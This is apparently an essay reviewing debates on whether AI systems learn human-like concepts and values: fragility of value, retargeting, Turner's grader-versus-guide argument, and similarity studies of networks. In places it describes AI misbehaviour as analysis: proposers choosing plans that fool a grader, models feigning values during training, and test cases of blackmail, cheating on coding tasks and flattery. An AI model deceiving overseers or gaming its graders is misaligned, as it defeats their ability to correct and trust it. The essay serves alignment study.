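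Yudkowsky counts both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. Another commenter argued that values are reflective because people care for its own sake about being in some states of mind, such as delight, and avoiding others, such as pain, and because they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe has a reason to consider itself only if it is blue itself.

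Yudkowsky didn't explain why corrigibility qualifies. One plausible reason is that an AI that accepts correction must also avoid misleading the people who might correct it. To do that, it has to predict what they would find surprising, important or easy to understand.

The obvious objection is that the inner workings of human minds are part of the AI's environment. Whether something is "easy for Alice to understand" is a fact about Alice, and an AI can learn it like any other fact. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter who defended this view, thought he could learn to predict what an intelligent extraterrestrial finds easy, or considers ethical, without using the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself.

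This is a good answer to the suggestion that an AI would lack the concept altogether, but a weaker one to the worry about length. You can judge whether Alice will follow a proof by trying to follow it yourself and seeing how hard it is. The concept is short for you because your brain, which works much like hers, supplies the rest of the information. An AI without a similar brain has to learn that information as facts about people, and those facts might not compress into something short.

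People's brains differ too. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether two random people should expect the same trouble understanding each other's instructions. Another commenter thought they mostly shouldn't, because human brains share a design, but that there would be exceptions, such as someone who can't suffer. Kokotajlo then asked how much difference is too much. Yudkowsky's graded claim is about which concepts should differ most, not about whether the differences are large enough to ruin an attempt to use them.

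### Variables for what people want

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq accepted that human values depend on how humans work internally, but argued that predicting people depends on this too. Predicting people by treating them as if they pursue goals takes little computation, so an efficient predictor should represent their values as fairly explicit variables. With less confidence, he expected it to also have a variable for what people would value after more thought. As he watches his cousin grow up, it helps him to have some idea of what the cousin will care about later. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make.

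This is the best reason in the exchange to expect the concept to be short as well as present, because computing a value once takes less computation than reconstructing it from scattered information each time. Finding the concept is harder. What people say they value, what their choices suggest they value and what they would value after reflection are three different things, and all of them are useful for predicting people. They agree in many ordinary cases, so a probe trained on those cases could end up tracking any of the three. Bushnaq thought that developers would need good interpretability to extract the variable, and he saw no particular reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble it.

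Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that there is a single set of human values to find. He compared people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat wants its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and each description fits its normal operation equally well. Similarly, someone who drives to work might want above all to survive but be bad at statistics, or might reason well and want something more complicated than survival. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so what we conclude about the person's values depends on what we count as a mistake.

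One reply was that if there is no fact about what a person wants, there is also no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them. That is fair, but it doesn't show that prediction will produce the right variable. A predictor can separate values from mistakes in whatever way makes prediction easiest, which may not be how the person would separate them. Someone who regrets a habit would call it a mistake, while the predictor might do just as well by treating the habit as something they want.

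### Love and humour

In *The Plan*, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell emphasise that the few numbers that summarise a gas are the same for any mind, whether human, alien or superintelligent. A commenter agreed that such natural abstractions exist, but argued that some concepts are natural only for minds with a certain architecture, giving "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" as examples.

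The same commenter had earlier explained why. Emotions such as awe and laughter are complicated products of evolution, and minds with emotions may be a small part of the space of possible minds. People also have built-in machinery for modelling other people, which an AI lacks. An AI might eventually form a concept of an emotion, but probably without understanding how the emotion feels.

The previous section's answer, that people are part of the environment, is partly convincing here. Language models train on a huge number of jokes and on people's reactions to them. Representing what people find funny would help them predict the next word, so they very likely have some concept of humour.

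A model's concept of funniness faithfully matches the human one only if the two also agree on new jokes. A person judges a new joke by hearing it and laughing or not, while the model has to rely on regularities it learned from old jokes. The two concepts may agree on new jokes if those regularities approximate what happens in a human brain. But if the regularities mostly track the form that successful jokes have taken so far, the model has learned a correlate of funniness. A model may not need to know how laughter feels to judge new jokes correctly, but having a brain that laughs is a great advantage.

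The commenter's other argument was about how values change. People revise their values as they learn and reflect, and how they do so seems to depend on the architecture of their minds. Even if developers made a model care about love as we understand it now, it might extend the concept in a direction that we wouldn't. The commenter therefore thought that we would need either an AI with our architecture or an indirect target, namely coherent extrapolated volition. This is Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. The commenter doubted that an AI would learn this concept without being taught it, and couldn't see how to aim a search at it even if one did.

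Bushnaq's argument would suggest otherwise, since he expected a predictor to represent something very similar. But his reasoning is weaker here than for people's present values. Hardly anyone finishes this kind of reflection, so a predictor gains little from knowing exactly where it would end. Another reply to the commenter was about the AI with our architecture. Such an AI would be more likely to contain our value concepts, but the shared architecture wouldn't make developers any better at pointing to them.

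### The philosopher and the quantum fields

Wentworth used an extreme case to show how a very capable AI could do without our concepts. He described an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Like the molecule-by-molecule forest, the model contains people and everything they think, but the AI doesn't use a concept of a person in its reasoning. Developers would have to specify any instruction in terms of those fields. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a system, which would need an absurd amount of computation.

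Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, objected that the AI could surely adopt our concepts when it needed them, just as a physicist can answer a mechanics question without bringing in relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why the AI would bother when it could simulate what happens after every sound its speaker might make and pick the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict what the grader will mark as correct without considering what the question means.

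Gooen then asked why this would matter if the AI performed just as well. Wentworth replied that it would perform well at the goal as the AI represents it. If you ask it to improve a company in a way you would accept, what counts as "the company" and as "accepting" depends on the AI's representation, which could turn out to be very different from yours in unfamiliar situations.

Another commenter thought problems would start when no human is around to accept or reject anything. Dukakis had suggested using the AI to simulate a brilliant philosopher and report the philosopher's moral opinions. Developers can't point to the philosopher inside the model, because they would see only field amplitudes. They have to train the model by rewarding outputs that match what the philosopher says or writes. A model could earn the full reward by predicting the philosopher, but also by predicting the sound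 waves in one part of the philosopher's room or the transistors in a computer that stores the philosopher's works.

Developers normally check how a model generalises by testing it on data they held back from training. That doesn't help here. Let $v(q)$ be the philosopher's verdict on question $q$, and let $m(q)$ be the verdict stored in the computer. The two are the same for every question in the records, so for any measure $\ell$ of how wrong an answer is,

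$$\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{test}}\ell\big(f(q),v(q)\big)=\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{test}}\ell\big(f(q),m(q)\big).$$

A model $f$ that learned to predict the transistors gets the same score as one that learned to predict the philosopher, no matter how many questions the test has.

Now the philosopher leaves and someone reuses the computer to store holiday photos. The transistors are still there, so the model's standard still refers to something. A system could still optimize for it, but the result would have nothing to do with moral philosophy.

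Developers could rule out this correlate by wiping the computer and asking the philosopher some new questions. But a philosopher must supply the answers for any test with an answer key, so no such test can distinguish "what the philosopher would think" from "the verdict that someone here is about to record". The most important cases are those where nobody gives a verdict, so they have no answer to compare with.

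Dukakis wasn't persuaded that this was a realistic problem. He argued that training on varied documents puts little pressure on a model to learn where each one is stored, and a lot of pressure on it to learn a good translation between its internal concepts and English. If models did fail on new data, their developers would lose money, which would give them a strong incentive to fix the failure. He also thought "accidental omniscience" was a better name for the problem than "alien concepts", since a model could have either without the other.

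The other commenter agreed that a more plausible model, one that doesn't represent the world in quantum amplitudes, could learn the philosopher's actual beliefs. Which target it learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of its architecture and training that favor some solutions over others. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about those biases.

Dukakis is probably right about the transistors. Tracking a person's beliefs takes much less of a model's limited capacity than tracking the hardware that stores their books. But the argument about test scores doesn't depend on quantum fields. "What the philosopher's admirers would applaud" is also a correlate that takes little capacity to track, and a model could learn it without knowing any physics.

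Asking the model what it has learned may not help either. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) points out that we usually learn about other people's concepts by asking them, which only works if they are honest, have a language and roughly share our concepts. We can't assume that an AI shares our concepts, because that is what we want to find out. The AI might also simulate what a human would say instead of translating what it represents.

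### Could an alien mind use our science?

David Jilk argued that an AI with thoroughly alien concepts would be much less dangerous than it sounds. If it can't understand what we want, it can't understand what we have discovered either. Our physics books would mean nothing to it, because it would have no concepts to connect to the words and equations. It would have to develop science from scratch by doing experiments, which take time however fast the AI can compute. It would also be bad at manipulating people, and might not know that we could unplug it. Jilk thought it could take decades or even centuries before such an AI could stop us.

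If the AI does share some of our concepts, he thought, it could probably build on them until it understood our values as well as our science. The argument from alien concepts would then be an argument that dangerous AI will take a long time to arrive.

This argument is strong against a literal reading of number 33, because an AI that could use a chemistry textbook but shared no concepts with us would be very strange. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's graded claim, under which the AI has a concept of electrons and can read about them. Following a physics book requires the concept of an electron but not the concept of awe. Jilk's remark about manipulation is more relevant to values, because an AI that can reliably manipulate people must have detailed information about what they want.

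That still only shows that the information is present. Another commenter rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but expects powerful AIs to understand people very well. The commenter compares such an AI to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks that governments do bad things because they contain evil people, who should be replaced with good people. The adult understands the child's theory perfectly but doesn't use it to think about politics.

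An AI might represent our concepts in the same way, as part of a model of how people think, and use that model when talking to people but not when making plans. Developers could perhaps find such a representation and use it to define the AI's goal. But it is hard to say what achieving that goal would involve if the AI's own picture of the world contains nothing that the concept describes, just as the adult's contains no evil people in the child's sense.

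### Having the concept and aiming at it

Yudkowsky also raised a concern that he described as entirely separate. He doubted that technology based on machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its developers choose, even if there is a fairly short mapping between what they want and the AI's internal concepts. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this than about concepts.

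Wentworth didn't think so, because he distrusts ordinary training too. That is why he looks to methods like retargeting. The remaining question about aiming is whether a direct edit could do better.

A commenter on *The Plan* argued that values can't be overwritten in a single place because they are spread messily across a whole mind. Suppose someone tried to edit a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life, including themselves. With a century of neuroscience, the editor might get the person to work on the problem for ten minutes, but over longer periods the person's habits, principles and attachments would take over again. The commenter expected values in the first human-level AIs to be just as spread out. If that is right, even a perfect match between the AI's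 concepts and human ones won't be enough for Wentworth's plan.

In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, someone else suggested that MIRI's talk of alien minds has mostly been about this. Researchers might find the concept of a flourishing life inside a model and still be unable to tell whether the surrounding computation is planning for it, revising it or not using it.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also emphasises motives. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary, they argue that AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. They often compare this to natural selection, which favoured humans who left descendants but produced creatures that want many other things.

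In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't have made humans care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, the biologist's measure of reproductive success, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI, by contrast, will plausibly have concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in its development, so training could attach the AI's motives to them. He accepts that a system can know what these words mean without being moved by them, but thinks having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape what the AI wants. If so, Yudkowsky's two worries are less separate than Yudkowsky suggested, since a concept that is short and present early in training should also be easier for training to aim at.

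## The case that an imperfect match can be good enough

An AI's concept of human values could differ from ours and still be good enough, if small differences don't lead to disaster. In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that they do because value is fragile. He thought that if an AI optimizes everything people care about except one part, the result may be worthless.

In each of his examples, the AI lacks one thing that people care about. An AI that sees nothing wrong with boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it doesn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that simulate a good life. If it doesn't care about consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation with nobody there to experience it. One defender of this view compares value to a combination lock, which won't open with only nine of its ten numbers right. The computer scientist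 Stuart Russell has described how this could happen. A system that optimizes some variables will often push the ones its goal leaves out to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

### From "slightly wrong" to "worthless"

Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind these examples. The closest he found is that two slightly different sets of values mostly agree about a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the AI's favourite outcome is no better by our standards than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

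He doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. In some cases the agreement holds even though the values differ. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants at least one, the first agent's ideal future gives the second everything it wants.

Human moral systems are a less comfortable example, because they agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a stretch of track and then go to opposite ends of the map. Nearly all of them recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, one might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another might recommend singing hymns for eternity inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

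The argument also depends on the AI optimizing to an extreme. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that this takes more than intelligence. In the usual story, the AI also has an unlimited appetite for resources, cares about the whole of the future, and cares only about outcomes. An AI that could get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources would have much less reason to take the rest. He thinks paperclips are a misleading example because a desire for paperclips is more than slightly wrong to begin with. It is much less clear how hard an AI would have to pursue slightly distorted versions of helpfulness and honesty before it behaved radically differently from an AI that was actually helpful and honest.

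Two more assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that a random outcome is worthless. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might deny this, since a universe of paperclips contains none. The second is that the AI gives no weight to what we want. If it gave our wishes even a little weight for their own sake, its optimization could promote our values too. But this would reduce the harm from a mismatch only if the AI's concept of what we want were good enough.

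The argument from extreme optimization that value is fragile should also apply between two humans, because it doesn't require their values to differ by any minimum amount. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetitions of a blissful moment, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, their ideal futures are worthless to him. Taken far enough, this reasoning would mean that none of us could trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves after reading a book that changed our minds.

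Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. One could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but he considers that a convenient hypothesis nobody has defended. Value may still be fragile, but anyone who trusts other people and not a slightly misaligned AI has to explain what makes people safe to trust, and why the same couldn't be true of an AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth also treats harm from maximizing a stand-in for value as dependent on particular conditions.

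### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the fragility examples involve the wrong kind of error. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face. But networks that have learned to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked at pictures from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and almost none were blatantly abnormal, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

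A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after machine learning changed the plan. A network that learned values from a lot of data should make smaller mistakes, such as having a slightly different concept of justice or valuing satisfaction a little more relative to joy. She couldn't describe a difference this small that would be catastrophic.

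She considers the worrying possibility that an AI might notice how rarely people act, conclude that we like things as they are, and crush every attempt to improve them. This is a more serious problem for her argument than she allows. An AI that learns from behaviour could easily make this mistake, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because people who are content and people who are merely stuck can behave the same way.

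Grace also doubts that human values are an exact target. People's values differ somewhat, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went, so human values are more like a region than a point. A future run by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one run by other people. She grants that this could still be a great loss to you if you would otherwise have had some say and your own ideal future is much better than anyone else's.

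Whether a match is good enough then depends on how close it is, and nobody knows how close it needs to be. Grace expects the gap to be small unless a model understands that it is in training and only pretends to have the values its developers want. In that case, its real values could be almost anything.

The faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without missing a major part of it, but weaker evidence that the concept would hold up under optimization. The website shows samples, which are more or less typical faces, whereas an AI that acts on its values looks for an unusually good outcome. The corresponding test would be to search every possible image for the one a network rates most face-like, and we can infer little about that image from ordinary portraits.

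As one response to Carlsmith's later essay points out, these failures are about generalization, not approximation. Grace is right that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. If an AI's valuation never differs from ours by more than $\epsilon$ on any outcome, the outcome it ranks highest is at most $2\epsilon$ worse for us than the best one available. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* models a related case, in which an alignment technique guarantees some similarity between the AI's values and ours before deployment. But a sample of typical cases can't guarantee that the error is small on every outcome. Jenner (2022) replied to Grace that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if the argument for risk is changed slightly. In the faces example, switching from samples to a search is such a change.

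A more recent argument draws on how current models misbehave. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites behavior such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as evidence of alien drives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people do all of these things, so the examples fit human drives better than alien ones. They founded the AI company Mechanize and have an obvious interest in the question, but their point about concepts is fair, because blackmail makes sense only to something that can represent what another person fears. The argument is less reassuring about outcomes, and one reader objected that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

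The appendix also mentions that today's models behave in alien ways when given strange, adversarial inputs, such as prompts designed to bypass their safety training. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect advanced AIs to be in environments that select their inputs adversarially. That depends on how the AI is built. If it searches for the plan that scores highest on its own concept of a good outcome, it will select adversarial inputs for itself.

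### Caring about a brother

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, observed that people care about one another even though their concepts of one another are imperfect. He doesn't know exactly what his brother wants. If every error in such a concept were fatal under enough optimization, a much more intelligent Turner would eventually ruin his brother's life while trying to help. Turner was confident that he wouldn't, and he expected his brother to make a good future for him too. He concluded that the argument from imperfect concepts to disaster proves too much.

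Turner wrote this as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, who answers that evolution selected for care between relatives. Turner replies that this explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works. The mechanism still seems to be an imperfect concept that optimization doesn't turn into a disaster.

But Turner's main evidence is introspection. He can imagine noticing that his plans would hurt his brother, and dropping them. In the discussion, one reader pointed out that his ability to notice relies on the same imperfect understanding, so it could fail in exactly the cases where he needed it. Another thought that human care works largely because the people being cared for can object. A medieval person with godlike power and no one able to object might have imposed a religious ideal on their family out of love.

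The reader who questioned Turner's ability to notice his own mistakes also suggested that Turner's concern for his brother might be perfect in the sense that matters. "Whatever my brother values" is a fairly simple target, and someone who keeps correcting their understanding of it doesn't need to have it right now. This is probably the best explanation of Turner's example. If so, an AI could be wrong about many details of what people want, as long as it has the right concept of what its beliefs are about and stays willing to revise them.

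### Guiding and grading

Turner himself came to think that the dialogue was somewhat confused. His better argument is about what an agent does with its concept.

In some alignment proposals, one part of the system proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them, for example by estimating how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training works perfectly and the proposer aims only for the highest possible score. If a plan that fools the grader scores higher than one that makes diamonds, the proposer will choose the plan that fools the grader. To make this safe, developers would need a grader that doesn't greatly overrate any plan the proposer could think of, and Turner considers building one hopeless.

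He contrasts this with an agent that values diamonds directly. Its concept of a diamond influences which plans it thinks of and which it pursues. A plan to trick itself into seeing diamonds everywhere wouldn't produce any, so the agent has no reason to find it attractive. Similarly, someone who wants to have fun will turn down a plan they expect would only fool them into predicting fun, while someone who wants to maximize their predictions of fun will accept it.

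Turner also thinks that real agents choose between a handful of plans instead of searching through all of them. This helps less than it seems to, because if the process that suggests those plans has been under strong selection, most of the optimization has already happened by the time the agent compares them.

Human values consist of thousands of separate influences on our decisions, and Turner expects this to provide some protection. If two people disagreed only about whether others should be allowed to drink coffee, they would annoy each other, but he doesn't think either would ruin the world for the other. Wentworth was unconvinced. People who like coffee want to drink it and have no great wish to fill the universe with it, so he thought we can learn little from such tastes about conflicts over what the world should be like. He also thought that losing a single influence could be catastrophic,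 as in Yudkowsky's boredom example, and that a search guided by rules of thumb can still amount to maximizing one implicit set of values. If he is right about the last point, an agent without a separate grader could still put the same pressure on its concepts.

### The diamond factories

A critic of Turner's distinction tested it by imagining an AI that values diamonds and runs fleets of factories to make them. The AI thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At this scale, even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is enormous, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The AI isn't trying to fool itself, but as it looks for more efficient methods, it will keep finding ones that produce stones at the edge of its concept of a diamond. The critic argued that this is already a search for errors in the concept, and asked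 how it differs from a search for errors in a grader.

A defender of Turner replied that the AI's desire for diamonds also governs how it reflects on its own thinking. If it notices that its concept of a diamond might be too loose, it will want to tighten it, because a loose concept puts the diamonds it wants at risk. It could look for savings elsewhere rather than accept stones that might not be diamonds. It might also refuse to accept 99.9% purity until it could commit itself to going no lower.

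Looking ahead is a good way to guard against gradual drift. Suppose that each new process makes stones 0.1% less pure than the last, and that the AI compares each new stone only with the previous kind. After 100 changes, purity will have fallen to about 90%. An AI that looks ahead can predict this decline and set a limit before it starts, whereas a proposer that optimizes only for a high score would accept any loosening that raises the score.

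But the AI's own concept sets the limit. If a stone with 5% impurities is a diamond under that concept but not under ours, the AI will check such stones carefully, find that they qualify, and make billions of them. Another participant in the discussion made the same point about adversarial plans in general. The AI decides which plans count as attacks on its values, and it might consider a plan clever that its programmers would call an attack.

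The critic accepted that an agent with its own values would try to avoid errors in them, but he still thought conflict between the developers and the AI was unavoidable in either design. Developers try to make the AI's goal represent what they want, while the AI looks for plans that score well by its goal, including plans that score badly by the developers' goals. The defender agreed that developers could install the wrong values in both designs, but thought a grader adds a second problem, because the proposer has a reason to exploit the grader even when the developers have trained everything as intended.

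Turner's distinction holds despite this objection, but it rules out less danger than his example of the two brothers suggests. A guided agent has no reason to corrupt its own judgment, which removes a serious danger, but it can still follow a slightly wrong concept. In the jeweller's case, an AI guided by sparkle would fill the vault with real zirconia without trying to deceive anyone.

The critic's comparison also leaves out the fact that a proposer seeking high scores looks for overrated plans, while a guided agent comes across them by accident. If the agent's concept mostly suggests plans like those it learned from, the agent will spend more of its time on cases where its concept and ours agree. An imperfect match is therefore more tolerable when the work is familiar. This protection is weaker in the factories, because the pressure to save energy keeps pushing the AI towards untried methods.

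### What retargeting would install

Wentworth's plan doesn't specify whether the new goal would guide the model's search or grade its results, and the two roles require matches of different quality.

The simplest version of the search works much like a grader: it predicts what each candidate plan would lead to, compares the prediction with the target concept, and returns the best fit. Even if the AI doesn't care about scores for their own sake, this search will favour plans that the concept overrates, and it will find more of them as it considers more plans.

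Wentworth's answer to Shah, that a general search can make its own rules of thumb, also allows for some guidance. After the edit, the search would work out new rules from the new target, and those rules would influence which plans it considered. But their purpose would be to find the best-fitting plan sooner, so they wouldn't provide the protection Turner has in mind. If the concept overrates a certain kind of plan, good rules of thumb would lead the search straight to it.

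Turner hoped to reward an AI for approaching diamonds until its existing concept of a diamond helped guide its decisions. Wentworth objected that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards. If the AI can represent those mistakes simply, training could tie its motives to them instead of to diamonds. Retargeting avoids this problem by setting the target directly, which is much of its appeal. But a single edit to the search's goal wouldn't give the AI the habits of thought that make Turner's agent cautious about its own concepts.

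Retargeting could in principle install either a grader or a guide. To install a guide, developers would have to connect the concept to the processes that suggest plans and review the AI's own reasoning. Wentworth's plan includes no method for this. The version he describes needs a concept that stays accurate when a search maximizes it.

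## How closely the concepts measured in today's networks resemble human ones

Ordinary objects are an easy test for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If networks don't form roughly human concepts of birds and furniture, there is little reason to expect them to form a human concept of a user's intention. Passing the test would be less conclusive than failing it, because Yudkowsky's graded claim also allows for some overlap in concepts that help predict the world.

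### Comparing a network with a person

The numbers inside a network have no obvious counterparts in a person's mind, so researchers compare the relationships between concepts. If a person and a network both represent a dog as more like a wolf than like a table, their concepts match in that respect, regardless of how each stores them.

One common way to get these relationships from people is to ask them for the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a collection of 1,854 kinds of object. Online workers saw photographs of three at a time, for example an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and picked the one least similar to the other two. Most people would probably pick the abacus, but if a cow replaced it, they would pick the beetle. The third object supplies a context for the comparison, and nobody has to rate similarity on a numerical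 scale. People often disagree, so no model can predict every answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives the highest achievable accuracy as about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

With enough answers from people, researchers can fill in a similarity matrix, a table in which each cell records how similar two objects are. They can make the same kind of table for a network, either from its answers or from the distances between its activations, and then correlate the two tables. This method, called representational similarity analysis, produces one number that summarizes all the pairs, including those as different as dogs and spoons.

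Nearest-neighbour overlap only considers what is close. For each of $n$ items, researchers list the $k$ most similar items according to system $A$, do the same for system $B$, and count how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of the ten nearest neighbours of "dog" are the same in both systems, "dog" scores 0.4. With $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, two unrelated systems would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

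A network can score highly on all of these measures and still misrepresent the one concept a developer needs. Suppose zirconia is one of 1,854 objects, and a network's similarities match human ones, except that it represents zirconia exactly like diamond. Only pairs that include zirconia can be wrong, and they make up about 0.1% of the table, so the correlation would barely change. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses these similarities for anything.

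### What chatbots pick as the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two commercial models. GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it compared written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 compared photographs. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets, matching a set that 12,340 people had already judged.

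The researchers then described each object with 66 numbers, fitted so that objects people or models tended to keep together had similar numbers. They fitted the numbers separately for people and for each model. Many of the 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or being food. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is real agreement, but the threshold is low, because a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

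People have dimensions for red, white and black that both models lack, whereas the models have finer dimensions for categories such as vegetables and headwear. Du and colleagues caution that a missing dimension doesn't show a missing ability, since people may simply count vegetables as food. The same caution should apply to the models' missing colour dimensions. GPT-3.5 was given general definitions of each object rather than descriptions of the particular photographs, which would have included more about how things looked.

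The paper's highest correlations are 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. They measure how well the 66 numbers reproduce each system's own judgments of 48 objects, not how closely the models agree with people.

These results describe the models' choices, but retargeting needs a concept inside the model. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, the similarity matrix based on its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with the human one, while the matrix based on its internal features had a correlation of 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which only processes text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen's features came from the last layer of the part that handles images, so there may be a more human arrangement in later layers, where the model combines the image with the question. Still, judging that image layer by the model's answers would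 greatly overestimate how well it matches the human arrangement.

### Lizards among the plants

Networks that only process images have a more specific problem. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people to pick the odd one out of three images. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some tested where a category ends. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of people, before and after retraining on human-like judgments.

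| Kind of triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The weakest model did little better than guessing on broadly different things. A standard image classifier put lizards close to some plants and fruits because their images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas people grouped lizards with other animals, even ones that look nothing like them.

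To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model to reproduce people's choices on the 1,854 objects. They then used this "teacher" to produce judgments on a much larger set of image triplets from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and trained the other models to match those judgments. The retrained models gave the majority's answers about broadly different things more often than people agreed with one another, which is possible because individuals often differ from the majority.

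Developers should find this encouraging, because the missing structure was fairly easy to teach. But ordinary training on photographs hadn't produced it, which is some evidence that the visual world alone isn't enough for a network to fully learn our concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that handles text as well as images. It did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but still well short of the retrained ones, which suggests that longer training or more data may not be enough either.

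In 32 of 40 comparisons, retraining also made the models better at recognising a new category from one example. If the human arrangement helps with other tasks, it is probably more than a human quirk. But most of those tasks involved sorting images into categories that people had chosen, which gave the human arrangement an advantage.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared over 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane people from Bolivia on increasingly abstract matching tasks. Each participant saw a sample and chose the option that matched it. The tasks went from matching by meaning, to matching by the regularity of shapes, to matching by relations. In a relational task, for instance, two identical circles might match two identical stars better than they match a circle and a star. As the tasks became more abstract,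 both the networks' and the macaques' choices differed more from those of adults.

The networks' internal similarities still shared some structure with those of every human group, even though the networks' choices were increasingly unlike an adult's. In Qwen, by contrast, human-like choices went with a less human-like layer. Evidence about a network's choices is therefore weak evidence about its internals, and vice versa, so researchers need to measure both.

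### Which bird is the most typical?

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. To them, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a dress is a better example of clothing than a plaster. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models represent categories this way, using psychologists' ratings from the 1970s of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study covered more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. It excluded closed models such as GPT-5 because the method needs access to a model's internals.

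They first sorted each model's representations of the items into clusters and compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groupings, models scored about 0.55 at the best layer. Size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older systems that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as current models.

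Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of how typical each item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best generally matched people's typicality ratings less well than the model's initial vectors did.

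Typicality matters for a faithful match because people are least sure about atypical members, so two similar concepts are likely to differ on those members first. But closeness to the category's name is a narrow test of typicality. The results show that this one simple measurement doesn't recover human typicality, but a model could still store it along some other direction or compute it only when a question requires it.

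Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping by adding the information needed to pick out an item to the spread of the vectors within each group, and the models' clusters scored better than the human categories. This comparison seems unfair to people because the clustering algorithm forms groups to keep that spread small, while people formed their categories without using the vectors.

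### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The studies so far compare networks with people. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a broader hypothesis about how networks compare with one another. Under this "Platonic representation hypothesis", increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or training data and whether they process images or text. If true, this would support the part of Wentworth's hypothesis about convergence, but not the part about human concepts.

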